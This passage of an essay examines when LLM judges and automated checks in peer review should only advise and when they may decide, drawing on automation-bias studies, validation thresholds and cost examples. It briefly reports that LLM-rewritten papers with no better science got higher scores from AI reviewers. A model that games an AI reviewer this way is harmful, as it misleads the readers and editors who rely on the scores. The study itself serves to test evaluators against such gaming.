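4. Measurement can show when a check is ready to decide.

So until measurement has shown that a check is ready, it should only advise.

### What people know before measuring

People often know something about a check before they test it. A program that counts pages applies an exact rule, so a few trials are enough to show whether it works. It is much harder to guess how an LLM judge will behave. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference under the conference's own guidelines. Four models accepted nearly every paper and two accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. These are old models, but someone who had tested only one could easily have misjudged the others.

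Not knowing a check's error rates matters only if they could change the decision. Suppose again that reading a report takes an hour and a missed flaw does as much harm as losing 30 hours. If the research-report check detects 80% of flawed reports, letting it clear unflagged reports saves 185 hours a month. If it detects only 50%, doing so loses 685 hours. Staff should therefore wait if they think the chance of 50% detection is more than about 21%. Unknown error rates are a reason to hold back LLM judges, but they give little reason to hold back a page counter.

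### How far advice moves decisions

Advice can change an outcome even when a person decides. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect at the ICLR 2024 conference in *The AI Review Lottery*. They used a detector of AI-written text and estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews with AI help. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than in other reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10.

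To see whether this affected decisions, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper that had none and whose other reviews gave the same scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if their other scores were borderline. If the 3.1 points applied to all of the about 3,660 submissions with at least one AI-assisted review, the effect would be roughly 110 acceptances.

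The reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway. The study also doesn't show that the extra acceptances were mistakes.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an experiment at ICML 2026 in which the policy on LLM use had almost no effect on acceptance rates or scores. The organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a policy that banned LLMs or one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Among surveyed reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using LLMs, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. But even the permissive policy forbade asking an LLM to assess a paper, which is what a check does when it flags a report. Although some reviewers broke that rule, the experiment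 mainly tested help with reading and writing.

The second premise holds to a degree. Automatic rejection would send back all 135 sound reports that the check flags each month. If the check only advised editors, and they followed a third of those wrong flags, they would send back 45. The more often editors overrule the check when it is wrong, the safer advice is than an automatic decision.

### Whether people can tell good flags from bad

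The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An editor makes an error of commission by rejecting a sound report because the check flagged it, and an error of omission by skimming an unflagged report and missing its flaw.

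People can make many more errors when the advice they see is wrong than when it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 14 points lower than those whose advice was correct. Neither comparison is with physicians who had no advice, so part of each drop may come from losing good help.

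People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested West Point cadets and members of the public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This is evidence against blind trust, but it doesn't support the premise that people can tell good flags from bad ones. An editor who dismisses most flags avoids acting on false alarms but also misses correct warnings.

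On balance, advice often helps. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis. Even with the worst model, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 6.6% of cases.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these experiments mostly tested AI advice.

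The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

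*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for generative AI across 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of results that included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each step, so the similarity to the earlier analysis's results is reassuring.

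Neither analysis supports letting an unmeasured check decide, because an organisation has to measure both the check and the people it advises to know which is better. The analyses do show that keeping a check as an adviser after it has proved better than those people can give worse results than letting it decide. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to an LLM scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

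The type of task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks but possible gains when people created something, such as text. *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, a small study by Livaudais and Iourovitski, reports a gain in written reviews, which people rated from 0 to 5. Reviews by people using the researchers' own AI tool scored 4.2, compared with 3.8 for the tool alone and 3.3 for people alone. Advice may therefore improve a written review more than it improves the verdict.

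An invented month shows what the organisation would have to measure. Suppose that an editor working alone catches 70% of flawed reports and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. With the check's flags, the editor becomes more suspicious of flagged reports and less careful with the rest:

| Reports | Editor alone rejects | Editor with flags rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 flawed, flagged | 56 | 72 |
| 20 flawed, not flagged | 14 | 8 |
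| 135 sound, flagged | 7 | 27 |
| 765 sound, not flagged | 38 | 31 |

With the flags, the editor catches 10 additional flawed reports but also rejects 13 additional sound ones. The check's own error rates don't predict these changes, which depend on how the editor reacts.

Better presentation can improve how people react to advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received AI advice, half of it wrong. Some also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of how reliable the advice was on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but it suggests that measuring a check's reliability is useful even if the check will only ever advise.

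### What flags do to attention and incentives

Flags can cause trouble even if editors weigh each one sensibly. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that automated signals shape attention and incentives even under human oversight. Once a tool lists or ranks a paper's problems, reviewers read the paper with that list in mind. Authors then put more effort into what the tool can detect and less into what it can't, such as developing better theory.

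Hullman accepts AI for integrity filtering, which checks for basic problems such as fake references or results that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. She objects to epistemic filtering, which uses detectable signals to judge scientific value. For example, a tool might favour results that hold up under many variations of the analysis. But a false result can hold up under every variation if they all use the same faulty data. Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem if the tool's developers haven't worked out what the signal means, because the reviewer is unlikely to know either.

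Hullman's remedy is to make developers specify how a signal should inform a particular decision. For the research-report check, this might look as follows:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| What the flag should indicate | The data do not support the main conclusion |
| Signal | The LLM judge's verdict under version 4 of the criteria |
| Decision | Whether an editor reads the report closely |
| Assumption | The report describes its data and methods honestly |
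| Where it fails | Invented data that fit the conclusion |
| How editors may misread it | They take a pass as proof that the report is sound |
| How authors may adapt | They write "is linked to" instead of "causes" but keep the same recommendation |

A stricter version also calculates how much the signal improves the decision. If each missed flaw loses the organisation 30 hours, the flags save 185 hours a month. If each missed flaw loses it 50 hours, the organisation should read every report anyway, so the flags don't improve this decision.

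Writing down the assumptions takes little effort and would expose many vague claims. But Hullman doesn't test whether reviewers make better decisions with such a specification, and having one won't stop authors from adapting.

Baumann and colleagues would go further and not let AI write reviews until it resists gaming and preserves diversity of opinion. When they had an LLM rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers scored the papers 0.45 points higher. Hullman objects that any reviewer based on such signals can be gamed. That is probably true, but Baumann and colleagues ask only that gaming not be trivially easy, so they disagree with Hullman less than it seems.

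### Advice spoils the evidence

Showing people a check's verdicts also makes it harder to find out how good the check is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had worked unaided, but 0.79 when the same answers were measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective, and experts might be harder to sway.

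The same thing could happen with the research reports. Suppose editors confirm all 80 correct flags and a third of the 135 wrong ones. The check's precision would appear to be 125/215, or 58%, when it is really 37%. If the organisation had decided to allow automatic rejection once half of the flags were correct, it would allow it even though the check had not met that threshold.

This is a strong reason to begin with silent running. A compromise is to have editors record their own verdict before they see the check's, as experts should when they label validation reports. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first also reduces over-reliance. But editors still have to read every report in full, so the check saves them no time.

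### When "until" could mean "never"

The fourth premise holds only if validation ends at some point. But people's criteria change as they read, providers replace models, and authors adapt to the checks. A cautious organisation can always find a reason for one more test, and so can keep a check advisory indefinitely, even one meant to be advisory only until calibrated.

The threshold and the length of the test should be set in advance. The study *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* did something similar. Clinicians reviewed suggestions without knowing whether they came from a model or from the original clinicians. The study would count the two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per patient visit.

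For the research reports, the threshold can come from the costs. If a missed flaw costs 30 readings, clearing unflagged reports pays as long as fewer than 1 in 30 of them, or 3.33%, are flawed. The staff could grant authority if the upper end of the 95% interval is below that figure. In the example, 20 of 785 unflagged reports are flawed, or 2.5%. This check would have only a 57% chance of passing a three-month test, but an 88% chance of passing a six-month one. (The calculation assumes that the editors' labels are correct.)

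The staff should also decide what happens if the check fails. They might, for example, revise and retest it once before abandoning it. A threshold set in advance can still be wrong, but it defines when the advisory period ends, and anyone who wants to postpone the decision has to say why.

### The case against waiting

If the check is as good as the example assumes, running it silently for six months forgoes 185 hours of savings a month, or 1,110 hours in total. The loss is greater if editors have time to read only 215 of the 1,000 reports and the rest go out unread. Without the flags to order the queue, editors find about 22 flawed reports instead of 80, so about 58 more go out each month.

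Waiting also keeps human review in place, and people seldom measure its errors. Only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw in the experiment mentioned earlier, and one NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted. Conferences don't normally test reviewers on 200 labelled papers before letting them recommend rejection. If an unknown error rate disqualifies a program from deciding, it seems that it should disqualify most people too. Requiring validation only for the program favours the existing system, even if that system is worse.

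This is a serious objection, but editors' mistakes don't show that the check makes fewer. They are a good reason to measure the editors' error rate too. A silent run can measure both the check and the editors if specialists independently re-read a random sample of reports.

A check can also be used while it is still being measured. The organisation that can read only 215 reports could randomly choose 165 flagged reports and 50 unflagged ones, and mix them without telling the editors which are which. The editors would find about 63 flawed reports, most of what they would find by reading only flagged ones, and the staff would get labels for both groups that the flags hadn't influenced.

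Another reply is that a person can be held accountable. ICML made reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whatever AI tools they used. An author can ask a person for reasons, and a conference can remove a careless reviewer. However, an organisation can also take responsibility for a program's verdicts. Accountability requires a named person who answers for the system and has the power to stop it, but it doesn't by itself require a person to judge every case. Authors also need to be able to appeal to someone who will read the report afresh, since running the same check again is likely to repeat any mistake.

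The best reply is that a program can repeat the same error across all cases. Suppose each editor wrongly rejects 15% of sound reports, the same share that the check flags. If the editors' errors are independent, a sound report submitted to two editors has only a 2.25% chance of being rejected by both, so about 20 out of 900 would fail twice. If the check decides both times and repeats its verdict, all 135 reports it flags fail twice. Those 135 reports may also have something in common, such as an unusual method, in which case the check shuts out a whole line of research. If every journal uses the same model, trying another journal won't help much.

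There is some evidence for this kind of repetition. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Kim and colleagues had an AI judge rate individual criticisms of a paper. Several AI reviewers had criticized one experiment for lacking replication. The judge rated all of those criticisms significant, with almost the same reasoning each time, while the experts consistently rated them as only marginally significant.

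Human errors aren't fully independent either, because reviewers in a field often share its prejudices. Staff who find one repeated error can also often correct all the others by changing a single rule. But until they find one, the harm continues in every affected case.

The same reasoning supports combining people with programs that make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than either alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people helped because it made different mistakes from theirs. That benefit shrinks if people adopt the AI's answer before forming their own.

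### Five policies

The original rule is only one way to introduce a check:

| Policy | Harm while error rates are unknown | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Editors follow some wrong flags | How editors use the flags | Spoils the labels |
| Silent running first | None from the check, but people lose its help | Error rates on live cases | Cannot show how editors react |
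| One-way authority | One kind of error takes effect without review | Errors among the cases people still read | The other errors stay hidden without audits |
| Authority according to reversibility | Small if people notice errors and can undo them | Corrections and complaints | Nobody complains about a missed flaw |
| Randomised trial of the whole process | Limited to the cases in the trial | Effect on final outcomes | Slow and expensive |

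Silent runs and randomised trials test different things. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can't directly show whether a tool reduces workload. *AI as an intervention* argues that tools should be judged by whether they improve patient outcomes, and recommends silent trials as preparation for randomised ones, which are expensive. NeurIPS has designed a similar experiment for peer review. Reviewers use an LLM under different levels of guidance, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

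Trials can also show that advice influences people less than feared. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The chatbot may still have changed some decisions without affecting the notes, but the result is a reason not to assume that laboratory findings on automation bias apply everywhere.

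If people are already reading the cases, it is usually better to run an unmeasured LLM judge silently before letting it advise anyone. This does no direct harm and produces labels the judge hasn't influenced. The judge should start advising once staff know its error rates and can tell editors how to interpret a flag. A randomised trial can then test the editor and the check together, if the stakes are high enough to justify it. One-way authority and reversibility are more useful for deciding which powers to give the check later, although they justify using some simple checks immediately.

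### A formatting check

A conference wants a program to detect submissions that exceed the page limit or reveal the authors' names. Verma describes how AAAI removed papers that broke such rules before its AI reviewed the rest. Suppose each flag triggers a message giving the author two days to correct the file or report a mistake. If 900 of 1,000 papers comply, 5% of those are wrongly flagged, and each reply takes ten minutes, authors would spend 7.5 hours in total answering wrong flags. Staff would need 50 hours to check all 1,000 papers at three minutes each.

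After a quick test on old submissions, it makes sense to let this check make decisions almost at once, with its authority limited by how easily each decision can be reversed. Running it silently for months would take more work than it could save, and a randomised trial would be absurd. If the check only advised at first, staff would have to confirm page counts by hand. Staff should still inspect a sample of the papers that pass, because an author whose name the check missed has no reason to report it.

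The decision is reversible only because of the two days. If the program rejected papers as soon as it flagged them, a miscounted page could set an author back a year. A check can have severe consequences even when its evidence is simple. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that ICML rejected 497 papers without full review because 398 of their authors, who were also reviewers, had broken rules on LLM use that they had agreed to. The conference found the violations with watermarked PDFs, which provide more direct evidence than a general detector of AI-written text. Such a detector often mistakes polished human writing for AI writing and could produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a conference of that size.

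### An accept-or-reject verdict

The same conference might want an LLM judge to accept or reject papers. A wrong rejection can delay an author's career, and a wrong acceptance can mislead readers long after someone corrects the record. Appeals help only the rejected authors who file them, so the option to reverse decisions doesn't justify letting the judge make them before it has been validated.

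Unvalidated checks should start with the silent run and specialist audit already proposed for automated reviewers. Showing a verdict to the people who decide would influence the decisions that the conference needs as labels. Authors can certainly use AI reviews to improve a draft, and the AAAI pilot showed that people find such reviews useful.

If the judge does well, the next step is to test it as an adviser by randomly assigning papers to reviewers with and without its help. In the invented example above, the editor let through 30 flawed reports in 1,000 when working alone and 20 with flags. A trial would need about 3,800 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop from 3% to 2%. A large conference has enough papers, but specialists would also have to find out which accepted papers are flawed. The organisation with 1,000 reports a month would need nearly eight months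 of submissions.

After that, a check might be given one-way authority over a narrow question, such as whether a paper's figures contradict its conclusion. Automatic rejection would still have to meet the cost rule, which a check with 37% precision fails unless a wrong rejection does the author very little harm. Even a much more precise check would need regular audits and a way for authors to appeal to a human, since it could reject every paper of a certain kind for the same mistaken reason.
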